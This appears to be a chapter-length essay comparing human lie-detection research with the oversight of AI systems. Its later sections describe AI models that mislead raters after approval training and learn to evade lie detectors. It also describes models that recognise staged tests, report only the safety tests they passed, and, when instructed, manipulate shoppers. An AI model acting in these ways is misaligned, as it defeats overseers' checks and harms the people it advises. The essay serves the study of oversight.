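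By 2013 the agency had spent about $900 million on this. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the available research did not support using behavioural signs to identify dangerous passengers. Part of the report's argument rests on the same laboratory meta-analyses that produced the 54% figure, so that part adds no independent support to them.

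The evidence from airports is more informative. GAO interviewed 25 officers, and 21 said some of the signs were subjective. The rate at which officers referred passengers for extra screening also varied greatly between airports. GAO also cited a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers officers picked for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen ones to need further questioning. But the researchers found no difference when they compared the picked passengers with others of similar physical appearance, and concluded that the officers had mostly been profiling.

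The TSA's main defence was a validation study published in 2011 by its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security. It compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had chosen using the signs with 71,589 chosen at random, and the officers' choices included substantially more "high-risk" passengers. GAO objected that the officers knew which passengers came from the random sample, and that 18 of the 43 airports joined more than seven months late, when passengers and traffic may have differed. "High-risk" also meant carrying a forged document or a seriously prohibited item, or being arrested, so the signs may help officers find nervous smugglers without helping them recognise terrorists. The department considered these limitations minor. GAO concluded that the study did not establish whether the signs work.

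The department rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding, partly because it disagreed with GAO's analysis of the signs. In March 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from the TSA's headquarters budget until the TSA produced evidence that the signs worked, and the TSA sent a report that August. The TSA also cut its list from 94 signs to 36 and in 2017 cited 178 sources to support them. GAO found that 175 of the sources contained no valid evidence for any specific sign on the list, and that the other three could support eight of the 36 signs. The TSA ended the programme that same year and began moving its officers into ordinary screening. TSA officials said GAO's recommendation was one of several reasons for reducing the number of officers.

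The programme ran for about ten years after its national launch without anyone establishing whether it worked. This was partly because officers seldom learn about their misses. When they let a dangerous passenger through, there is usually no record of the mistake. People who approve AI outputs on impression have the same problem.

### Strategic use of evidence

Police interviewers often know something about a case before they meet the suspect. Strategic use of evidence is a method for getting the most out of that knowledge by controlling when the suspect learns of it:

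1. The interviewer gathers reliable information about the event from sources other than the suspect, and does not reveal it.
2. The interviewer asks for a free account of what happened.
3. The interviewer asks about the matters that the evidence covers, still without mentioning the evidence.
4. Late in the interview, the interviewer discloses the evidence a piece at a time, asks the suspect to explain any conflict, and compares the answers with the earlier account.

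Suppose a camera recorded the suspect entering a bookshop where someone stole a wallet. A thief who doesn't know about the camera has a reason to leave the shop out of his story, while a customer who went in to buy a book doesn't. If the interviewer opens by mentioning the camera, the thief can say that he was browsing, and his account becomes hard to tell from the customer's.

In 2006 Maria Hartwig and three colleagues tested the method with 82 police trainees, training half of them to use it. Each trainee then interviewed one mock suspect. The trained interviewers judged 85.4% of the suspects correctly and the untrained ones 56.1%. Both groups had evidence to use, so the advantage came from how they used it. With only 41 interviews in each group, the true advantage could be anywhere from about 11 to 48 percentage points, but even 11 would exceed the usual gain from training people to read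 cues.

Later research also supports this method. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, reviewed the main methods of judging what people say and considered this one the most promising that a human interviewer can use. They cite a meta-analysis by Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021), which found that guilty participants contradicted the evidence much more often when the interviewer disclosed it late rather than early (*g* = 1.72, 95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.25). Oleszkiewicz and Watson warned of small-study effects, the tendency of small experiments to report larger effects than big ones, so the true figure is probably lower. An earlier meta-analysis had found an effect of 1.06. Neither figure converts directly into a share of correct verdicts, because an interviewer still has to decide what a contradiction means.

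Innocent people also contradict the evidence, because they forget, confuse one day with another, or sometimes hide something embarrassing that has nothing to do with the crime. Brennen and Magnussen therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt. The evidence can also be wrong, in which case an honest suspect will contradict it. Because the method needs independent facts and a skilled interviewer for each case, it suits questioning a few suspects but not screening airline passengers.

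With an AI system, the evidence might be a record of the commands it ran. An overseer could ask the system what it did before showing it any of the record. This would work only if the system could neither alter the record nor tell how much of it the overseer had seen. The experiments all used human suspects, so it is unclear how well the method would work on AI systems.

### Active questioning

Some interviewers have no evidence to hold back and must rely on their questions. The laboratory comparisons showed that ordinary questions make people more trusting but no more accurate, which Levine calls the "probing effect". An overseer who asks an AI system a few follow-up questions may likewise become more confident without judging it any better. Levine's review *Active Deception Detection* (2014) distinguishes such "mere question-asking" from questions that use evidence or seek a confession,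 which can be highly effective.

His best-known demonstration of this used a cheating game. According to the National Communication Association, an American scholarly society, a realistic experiment needs speakers who decide for themselves whether to lie and researchers who know for certain what happened. In the game, each student took a difficult quiz for cash with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The experimenter left the room, giving them a chance to look at the answer sheet, and an interviewer later asked each student about the quiz.

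*Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes the interviews, in which a professional interrogator asked students how they had known the answers, how someone might go about cheating, and what their partner would say when questioned next. He threatened an investigation if anyone had cheated to sabotage the study, but suggested that cheating for the money would not be so bad. Four of the 33 students had cheated, and all four confessed within about four minutes. The interrogator classified everyone correctly. In a second experiment, five federal agents conducted 89 interviews, and cheating had occurred in 40 of the games. The agents obtained 34 confessions, and their accuracy ranged from 94.7% to 100%. Nobody in either experiment confessed falsely.

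Confessions account for nearly all of this success. In the first experiment, someone who called every student honest would have been right 88% of the time. In the second, someone who believed everyone except those who confessed would have scored 93%, almost as high as the least accurate agent. The questions therefore worked by getting cheaters to admit what they had done, and the experiments provide little evidence of how well experts judge a person who keeps denying it. In the second experiment, only six cheating cases ended without a confession.

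The absence of false confessions is encouraging, but the interviews were short and were about a quiz. The stakes and pressure are far greater in a police station, and the first interrogator's tactics came from the Reid technique, whose list of cues has had mixed results in training experiments. Levine, quoted in Medical Xpress (2014), says bad questioning can also push accuracy below chance and make honest people look guilty.

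Seeking a confession also depends on what the suspect wants and fears. A student may admit to cheating because the truth seems likely to come out and an excuse is available. A language model can produce a confession as easily as a denial, and it may confess in response to a leading question regardless of what happened. A model's admission is therefore most useful when it points to something the overseer can check.

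Another family of methods tries to make lying harder. Interviewers ask people to tell the story in reverse order, ask questions they could not have prepared for, or press them to say more, on the theory that liars have more to keep track of. Meta-analyses put the accuracy of observers trained in such methods at about 70% to 75%. Brennen and Magnussen doubt these figures. The research shows signs of publication bias, and when Levine and two colleagues reanalysed the data behind the 70% figure, they found a much smaller advantage, with the most favourable results coming from the least reliable measurements. In one experiment, the accuracy of experienced American police officers reportedly rose from barely above chance to around 90% after eight hours of training, but much of the evidence for the method they were taught comes from a single laboratory. The theory also assumes that keeping a false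 story straight is tiring, which may be true for a tired suspect but which there is less reason to expect of a language model.

### Checkable details and repeated interviews

In 2014, Galit Nahari and two colleagues proposed that liars prefer details nobody can verify, because an investigator might check the details they invent. Police can check little if a suspect says she was alone in her kitchen, but if she says she was on the number 25 bus, they can question the driver and other passengers and perhaps find camera footage. Interviewers who use this approach ask for checkable details and count how many the person gives.

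A later meta-analysis of 28 comparisons, which Brennen and Magnussen summarise, found that truth-tellers give more checkable details than liars, as predicted (*d* = 0.49), but that liars don't give more uncheckable ones. By the same conversion as for content analysis, the best cut-off would classify about 60% of statements correctly. Most of the studies were too small, the inventors of the approach co-wrote many of those with the largest effects, and nobody has shown that it works in the field. There is also no agreed number of checkable details below which an interviewer should disbelieve someone.

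Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, points out that the number of verifiable details is still a cue, because counting details ignores what they are and whether they are true. He advises interviewers to ignore demeanour, investigate before they interview, look up whatever they can, and keep revising their assessment as new facts arrive.

Investigators can also interview someone twice and compare the accounts. A contradiction means that at least one statement is wrong, but the error may be honest. Consistency also proves little, because liars deliberately repeat the same story. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, report that consistency separates liars from truth-tellers when the interviewer's questions make it hard to repeat the story, and that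 evasive answers also differ between the two groups.

Agreement between two statements is weaker evidence than agreement with the facts, because a well-prepared lie can be coherent. Blair, Reimer and Levine compared the two kinds of consistency in 2018 and found that agreement with outside information was the better guide. An overseer can easily put the same question to many fresh copies of an AI model that have no memory of each other's answers. If the answers differ, the overseer has something to investigate, but matching answers may all be false in the same way, since the copies are the same model.

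### What the interviewer still has to judge

A person still makes the decision with all of these methods. Someone must choose the questions, decide whether two statements conflict, and consider innocent explanations. The methods change the material that person has to judge. Levine's team showed recordings of the cheating interviews to students and asked them who had cheated. The students were right 93.6% of the time for the five agents' interviews. Published accounts differ on the first interrogator's interviews, with Jarrett giving 92.7% and Medical Xpress 79.1%. Even the lower figure is far above the 54% that people usually achieve from recordings. Because the students had no expertise, the improvement must have come from what the interviewers had drawn out, including confessions.

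People may not use better material even when they have it. Brennen and Magnussen report that judges who knew the incentives did worse when they could also see the speaker. They also describe an experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which a program classified written accounts of people's plans for the coming week as true or false with 69% accuracy. When people could adjust or overrule the program's verdicts, accuracy fell to chance. An investigator can guard against this by deciding before the interview which facts to compare, what will count as a contradiction, and what will happen if one appears, so that the suspect's manner has less chance to influence the result.

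## What rare deception and training pressure imply in theory

Someone overseeing an AI system probably sees a few deceptive outputs among very many honest ones, whereas most laboratory experiments use an even mix. Training may also have rewarded the system for whatever its reviewers accept. Both differences make a modest ability to spot lies less useful, by an amount that can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

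### One thousand outputs, ten of them deceptive

Suppose 10 of an AI system's 1,000 outputs are deceptive, a base rate of 1%. A reviewer reads them all for signs of deception and does as well as the average laboratory judge, with a hit rate of 47% and a false alarm rate of 39%. On average, the reviewer flags 4.7 of the deceptive outputs and 386 of the 990 honest ones, so only 1.2% of the flags are correct.

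If the reviewer used the flags only to choose which outputs to investigate, all that reading would improve the selection by only about 20% over picking 391 outputs at random, which would include 3.9 deceptive ones on average.

A hypothetical lie detector could replace the reviewer. This program would catch 99% of deceptive outputs and raise a false alarm on 1% of honest ones.

| | Reviewer using cues | Detector |
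|---|---|---|
| Deceptive outputs flagged | 4.7 of 10 | 9.9 of 10 |
| Honest outputs flagged | 386 of 990 | 9.9 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.2% | 50% |
| Deceptive outputs in a random pick of the same size | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Share of unflagged outputs that are deceptive | 0.87% | 0.01% |

Half of this excellent detector's alarms are false, so a flag alone would be a poor reason to punish or retrain a model. But checking flagged cases would find deception 50 times as often as checking cases at random.

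Both results follow from Bayes' theorem, which for this purpose comes down to one line:

odds that a flag is right = odds of deception beforehand × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

Before any check, the odds that an output is deceptive are 1 to 99. The detector multiplies those odds by 99, making them even, while the reviewer multiplies them by 1.2. Nobody knows the real base rate for AI systems, and the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on it. If one output in ten were deceptive, 92% of the detector's flags would be right, but if one in a thousand were, only 9% would be.

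The same problem arose decades ago with the polygraph. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the American government, the National Research Council considered a hypothetical test of 10,000 employees of security agencies, ten of them spies. It assumed the test had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning that a random liar would score as more deceptive than a random truth-teller 90% of the time, and thought that real polygraph screening would do worse. Even with that accuracy, between 95% and 99.5% of the people who failed would be innocent, depending on how strict the threshold was. If the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty.

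A stricter polygraph threshold catches more spies but also accuses more innocent people. The National Research Council found signs that several agencies had chosen lenient thresholds. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department examinations, only 3% of people showed significant responses or volunteered substantive information. Yet officials widely believed that passing the test cleared a person of suspicion. The council warned that a pass adds very little to what officials already knew, which is that spies are rare.

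An overseer could easily make this mistake with AI outputs. Of the outputs the reviewer accepts, 0.87% are deceptive, compared with 1% before review. The reviewer will still seem reliable, because more than 99% of the accepted outputs are honest.

### Random checks

An overseer can instead pick outputs at random and investigate each one thoroughly, however honest it looks. Suppose the overseer checks 5% of outputs and a check catches 90% of deceptions. Each deceptive output then has a 4.5% chance of detection, and the chance that a system deceives 50 times without detection is

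(1 − 0.05 × 0.90)^50 = 0.955^50 ≈ 0.10, or about 10%.

At a base rate of 1%, those 50 deceptions would be spread over about 5,000 outputs, so the overseer would carry out about 250 checks.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to audits of organisations that handle data. An auditor who inspects eight of 20 controls and spots 80% of the deficiencies in them has a 32% chance of catching a given deficiency in one audit and a 69% chance over three. The book recommends making inspections more accurate or aiming them better, rather than hiring more auditors. Whether that is the best approach depends on the starting point. In the AI example the checks are already good, so perfecting them would reduce the chance of escaping detection only from 10% to 8%, while checking 10% of outputs instead of 5% would reduce it to less than 1%.

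Random checks are good at exposing repeated deception, but a system that deceives only once escapes them 95.5% of the time. If one bad output could do serious harm, the overseer has to check every output of that kind before using it.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent and that a check works equally well on every kind of deception. It counts a single catch as success, which makes sense only if the overseer then does something about the system. Most importantly, it assumes that the system cannot tell which outputs the overseer will check. If the system recognises four out of five checks in advance and behaves honestly on those occasions, its chance of deceiving 50 times undetected rises from 10% to about 62%.

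This assumption may fail if the checks are staged tests. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who wrote each of various prompts. It very often guessed an AI safety or machine-learning researcher for prompts from MASK, a set of scenarios that put pressure on models to lie, but rarely did so for prompts from real users. The result shows that the model can tell many tests from ordinary work, though it may not make this distinction unless asked. Overseers can avoid the problem by drawing their sample from real outputs after the system has produced them.

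Using the same 250 checks on outputs that the reviewer had flagged would lower the chance of 50 undetected deceptions from 10% to about 6%. But a system that learned to avoid the reviewer's cues would never be checked, whereas the way an output is written doesn't affect its chance of being randomly sampled. Random checks of *unflagged* outputs also show an overseer how much the reviewer or detector is missing, which the American airport programme never established.

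### Checks and incentives

Checks can also change how a system behaves, if failing one has consequences in training. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this with the economics of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the risk and cost of getting caught. One AI system answers questions and a second decides when to order a check. Leaving aside accidental errors by the first system, training discourages misbehaviour when

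check rate × (hit rate − false alarm rate) × (reward for passing − reward for failing) > gain from misbehaving.

Agarwal and colleagues mean only that training makes the behaviour more or less likely, so the model doesn't require an AI system that thinks about punishment.

False alarms enter the formula because a system that gets punished when it is honest has less to gain from honesty. For the reviewer who reads everything, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate is 47% − 39% = 8 percentage points. A check that catches 90% of deceptions and never raises a false alarm provides the same incentive when the overseer applies it to 9% of outputs.

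In the model, using heavier penalties instead of more checks can backfire if the checker also responds to rewards, because the checker has less reason to check a system that seldom misbehaves. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty leads to fewer checks, and the rate of good behaviour depends only on the checker's own rewards. Oversight may therefore weaken just when a system starts to look reliable. An organisation can prevent this by fixing the check rate in advance and keeping to it. When both parties are AI systems, they may also collude.

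Checking can even restore the value of a cue that is easy to fake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study a lender that scores applicants partly on assets they report themselves. In their example, inventing assets takes an applicant 0.2 units of effort, earning a credential takes 0.6, and getting caught faking loses the applicant 2 units. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss from faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. Above a 20% chance, it exceeds 0.6 and the applicant earns the credential instead. At 40%, for example, it is 1.0.

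By analogy, the amount of detail in an AI system's report could become informative again if overseers regularly checked some of the details and penalised false ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that more checking isn't always better, because checks sometimes condemn honest people. In their model, the best level of checking is the lowest one that removes the incentive to fake. They also assume that applicants know the chance of detection and respond sensibly to it, which may be a poor description of a language model during training.

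### How selection spoils cues

So far the hit rate has been held fixed, but it can fall when developers use the same signs to choose which outputs to reinforce during training.

Imagine that a model produces two kinds of falsehood, 100 of each. Reviewers catch 80% of the first kind, perhaps clumsy inventions, and 10% of the second, perhaps smooth distortions. Their overall hit rate is 45%. The developer then removes everything the reviewers flagged and trains the model on the rest. That leaves 20 falsehoods of the first kind and 90 of the second. If the model goes on to produce falsehoods in those proportions, the reviewers' new hit rate is

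(20 × 80% + 90 × 10%) ÷ 110 ≈ 23%.

After another round it is about 13%. It falls because filtering has removed the falsehoods the reviewers were good at catching. The reviewers are as skilled as before, and the effect doesn't require the model to have any information about them.

Whether this makes matters worse depends on what replaces the removed falsehoods. If truths replace them, the model has become more honest, though its remaining falsehoods are harder to find. If the model still produces 200 falsehoods, because raters like the smooth ones, about 155 get past the reviewers, up from 110 at the start. Training on human approval, which adjusts a model to produce more of what raters score highly, can apply this pressure, and experiments have shown that it can teach models to mislead raters.

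This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that monetary measures broke down once central banks adopted them as targets. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the popular wording comes from Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways it can happen:

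- Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, as in the example above.
- Strong selection pushes into extreme cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal.
- The regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal.
- Someone with different aims games the measure.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimising a measure depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. When such gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher can harm the goal rather than just stop helping it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that the gap is independent of the goal, and still find a case in which too much optimisation harms the goal. For an overseer, these results suggest checking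 a test's worst errors as well as its average accuracy.

Goodhart's law applies to procedures too. A procedure here means a check fixed in advance that tests a claim against something its source does not control. Suppose an overseer confirms that every paper a model cites exists, but doesn't read any of them. Training against that check removes citations of invented papers but not citations of real papers that don't support the claim. The 90% check in the random-check example could have the same weakness. If there are ten equally common kinds of deception, it might catch every instance of nine kinds and none of the tenth. Enough training would then leave only the tenth kind, and the hit rate would fall to zero even if the sample stayed random.

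Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested such pressure directly. They simulated raters who preferred a lie to the truth unless a lie detector flagged it. A lie that the detector missed scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a lie that it caught −1. If the detector catches a fraction *h* of lies, the average lie scores 2 − 3*h*, so honesty should score higher once *h* exceeds a third. But models that could try out many answers during training mostly lied when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, probably because they learned which lies it missed, and those always scored 2. When it caught more than 90%, the models became mostly honest. A strong penalty for drifting from the honest starting model also helped, as did a training method that uses only answers prepared in advance.

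Cundy and Gleave also compared detectors with random checks. If 10% of answers are lies and an expert can review 15% of all answers, random selection leaves the average lie earning about 1.5 points, more than the truth. With the same amount of expert time, a detector that selects suspicious answers for review can catch 80% of lies, so that lying earns less than the truth on average. This advantage lasts only while the model doesn't learn to evade the detector. It therefore makes sense to use both methods and to keep at least one check out of training so that it can reveal evasion.

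Better detectors reduce the problem but don't remove it. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) set the detector to catch 99% of lies in a larger follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. After training, undetected deceptions still made up 34% of the smallest model's answers and, more encouragingly, 14% of the largest model's. Most published detector scores come from tests without this kind of training pressure. *Did you lie?* (2026), which tested detectors on 31 models, lists the lack of such pressure as a limitation.

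### Do findings about people carry over to AI?

The findings about human judges should mostly carry over, because the overseer is still a person and is likely to have the same truth bias. The findings about human liars are harder to apply, because a language model differs from a person in ways that could make its deceptions easier or harder to detect.

Cues to deception are harder to rely on with a model than with a person. A model does not get nervous, but this matters little, because strong emotion did not make human lies easier to detect. Losing detail as a cue matters more, since a model can invent details very easily. A model also lacks the familiar baseline that a colleague's usual manner provides, because it can write in any style and its developer may replace it within months. Finally, the volume of output is very large, and at the reviewer's false alarm rate, a million outputs would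 produce nearly 400,000 flags.

Levine's explanation of the 54% accuracy figure makes the outlook even worse. He argues that most people lie well, and that judges beat chance only because a few transparent liars give themselves away. How honest most people seem has little to do with whether they are telling the truth. If he is right, even people's small skill in the laboratory depends on judging a variety of liars. Millions of copies of one model are more like a single liar, and training may already have removed its most obvious tells.

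An overseer can investigate a model in ways that no interrogator can investigate a suspect. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can rerun a model in slightly altered scenarios to see what drives its behaviour. They compare this with testing a dog that whines at the door to play in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit and isn't trying to change what the owner believes. Overseers can also question many copies of a model separately, and researchers can examine its internal activity, which might contain signs of deception that the text does not.

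The same researchers are cautious about how far this goes. Testing a deception detector requires examples that are definitely deceptive, and identifying those requires knowing what the model believes and intends. Models often play a role when a prompt invites it, and it is unclear whether that counts as deception. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it held to this so firmly that they thought its belief had changed, which would make its answer mistaken but honest. Questioning is also least reliable when it matters most, because a model keeping up a lie may lie in reply to every question.

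These difficulties are serious for lie detectors but less so for procedures, because an overseer who checks a claim directly can reject a false one without settling what the model believed. Intent still matters for predicting what the model will do next, and a mistake calls for a different response than a deliberate deception.

On balance, the human evidence gives little reason to expect unaided readers to detect deception by AI more accurately than the 54% they achieve with people, and some reason to expect them to do worse. It can't settle whether looking inside a model reveals deception, because nobody has had comparable access to a human liar.

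### What no procedure reaches

Some claims have no accessible ground truth. An overseer can't yet check a forecast for 2040, and may have no way to check a model's account of why it chose one option over another. Random sampling doesn't help, because the overseer has nothing to compare such claims with. The overseer can only choose not to rely on the claim, or ask for a different one that somebody can test.

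Fact-checking can also miss reports that mislead by leaving out true facts. Suppose a system runs four safety tests, passes three, and reports only those three. Every sentence in its report will pass a fact-check. An overseer can catch the omission only with a complete list of the tests from another source, which often doesn't exist. Lie detectors can have trouble with selective truths too. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, a museum exhibit credited a company with environmental goals that it was not pursuing. A trained model wrote that nobody had verified the claims, but that they came from the company's publicly reported goals. The detector put the probability of a lie at about two in a million.

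Finally, a procedure loses its value if the source influences its design. This can happen innocently, for instance when a busy overseer asks an AI system which of its figures to verify. If a system writes both a program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the program will pass. Someone else has to write the tests and keep them from the system until it has finished the program.

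## Experiments with people facing deceptive or manipulative AI

According to the selection argument, if training rewards a model for whatever reviewers accept, its remaining mistakes will be ones that reviewers miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this with human raters. It compared how accurately people judged the output of two small language models before and after training on human approval. During training, an automatic score stood in for the raters.

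One model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

The other model answered questions about a passage several thousand words long, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The raters were 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could read the passage but had only three minutes to judge each answer. The team trained this model in two ways, one using a score that imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and the other using a score that imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two models.

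| Task | Raters' error before training | Raters' error after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, score based on verdicts on similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, score based on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The models gave correct answers hardly more often than before. In the worst case, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. They did not put in less effort, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

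The programming result shows that procedures, like cues, can mislead people, because the students ran tests and did not rely on impressions alone. In a pilot, students wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. After training, some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so students depended more on their tests. The benchmark's larger set of tests still exposed the errors.

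None of this shows that the models believed their answers were false, so it is not clearly deception, which means causing a false belief on purpose.

### A flaw in the training set-up

The result now needs a large qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the program scoring the answers was not given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained received only the opening of each story, which in 86–88% of cases was too little to settle the question, so it could learn little except how to sound right.

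Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on general preferences, with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and its reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy barely improved, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain that pattern.

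Of the three set-ups, they reran only this one, and they did not repeat the human study. In the programming task they found a milder version of the same fault. Training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to a short length, which may have encouraged, to an unknown extent, the dense code that students found hard to read.

Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real reviewers often lack the time to read everything, but the original paper had not mentioned it. The finding that raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still holds. The claim that ordinary training produces such models is much weaker than it looked in 2024. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when the reward can't reflect whether an answer is correct. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models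 misled people far less often when they were wrong.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they add that commercial systems trained on user feedback have already done so.

### Shoppers steered by a chatbot

In most later experiments, researchers skip the training question. They instruct a model to steer people and then measure the effect, so the results show how vulnerable people are to manipulation, not how often AI systems manipulate them.

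Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the largest shopping experiment of this kind, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a Kindle book to keep. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

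| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

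Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and the five models did not differ significantly. The labels and the warning lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, which was also not significant. Hiding the intent made the chatbot harder to catch, but it also sold fewer sponsored books.

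After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said yes then named the products they thought the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of those named products that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. Someone who named one sponsored book and overlooked four others would score 100%. The detection figures therefore measure something different from the accuracy rates in lie-detection experiments, although they look similar.

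For the openly persuasive chatbot, the average breaks down like this:

22.3% noticed a bias × 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored ≈ 17.9%

People mostly failed by not noticing that the chatbot was biased. Those who did suspect something could usually tell which books it was promoting. When the chatbot hid its intent, only 14.6% of people noticed a bias, and 68.0% of the books those people named were sponsored.

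The 17.9% isn't comparable with the 54% from the laboratory, where guessing scores 50%, because a shopper who suspects nothing scores zero. The experiment also had no group that shopped without any promotion, so it can't show how often people would accuse a neutral chatbot. The 35.1% is hard to interpret because these participants knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that many did not think of openly labelled promotion as bias.

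Participants could then exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, so most people who had wanted the book still wanted it. The persuasion may have worked very well, or the book may simply have been good, since the sponsored titles were selected at random.

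### Noticing, resisting and judging correctly

That ambiguity arises because three outcomes are easy to confuse. Noticing means realising that a source is trying to steer or deceive. Resisting means not believing or doing what the source is steering people towards. Judging correctly, which is the overseer's job, means accepting what is sound and rejecting what isn't.

Noticing manipulation, resisting it and judging well can each occur without the others. A shopper may recognize a sales pitch and buy anyway. Someone who rejects all advice resists every manipulation but judges badly, and someone who checks the price may reject a bad offer without suspecting the seller.

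Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems about money or personal relationships. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, so the study could measure whether people judged correctly. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser, and rated the options again. Some advisers tried to help, some had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and some had the same kind of aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

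In the financial scenarios, about 60% of decisions moved to a harmful option after people talked with either kind of manipulative adviser. With the helpful adviser, the paper reports 28% in its detailed results and 36% in its abstract, but the conclusion is the same with either figure. In the emotional scenarios, about 42% of decisions moved to a harmful option with the manipulative advisers and 13% with the helpful one. The helpful adviser moved 32% of financial decisions to the best option, while the manipulative ones moved only about 5%.

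Yet between 76% and 87% of participants found the manipulative advisers helpful. The figure for the helpful adviser was higher for advice about money (97.5%) but about the same for advice about relationships (87.1%). At most 28.9% of participants mentioned ulterior motives when the advice was about money, and at most 9.7% when it was about relationships. Nobody had asked them about motives, so some may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

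*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether people noticed manipulation and whether they resisted it. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. In ten of its 28 messages, the chatbot followed instructions to manipulate the user, for instance by flattering them, claiming human memories, or introducing a topic they hadn't raised. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative. The researchers also recorded how often people followed the chatbot's recommendation after a manipulative message.

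One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five kinds of manipulation beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example. For the last two groups, a separate program monitored the conversation, and a cartoon dog barked when the program detected manipulation. People in one group could dismiss the warning, while those in the other had to type a reply before continuing.

| Group (30 people each) | Manipulative messages flagged, on average | Steered recommendations followed |
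|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and written example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

The median participant in every group flagged nothing, and 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. Flagging did not differ significantly between the groups. But the dismissible warning cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed by 18 percentage points. It did not raise awareness of manipulation. Afterwards, people in that group thought there had been about as much of it as people in the other groups did.

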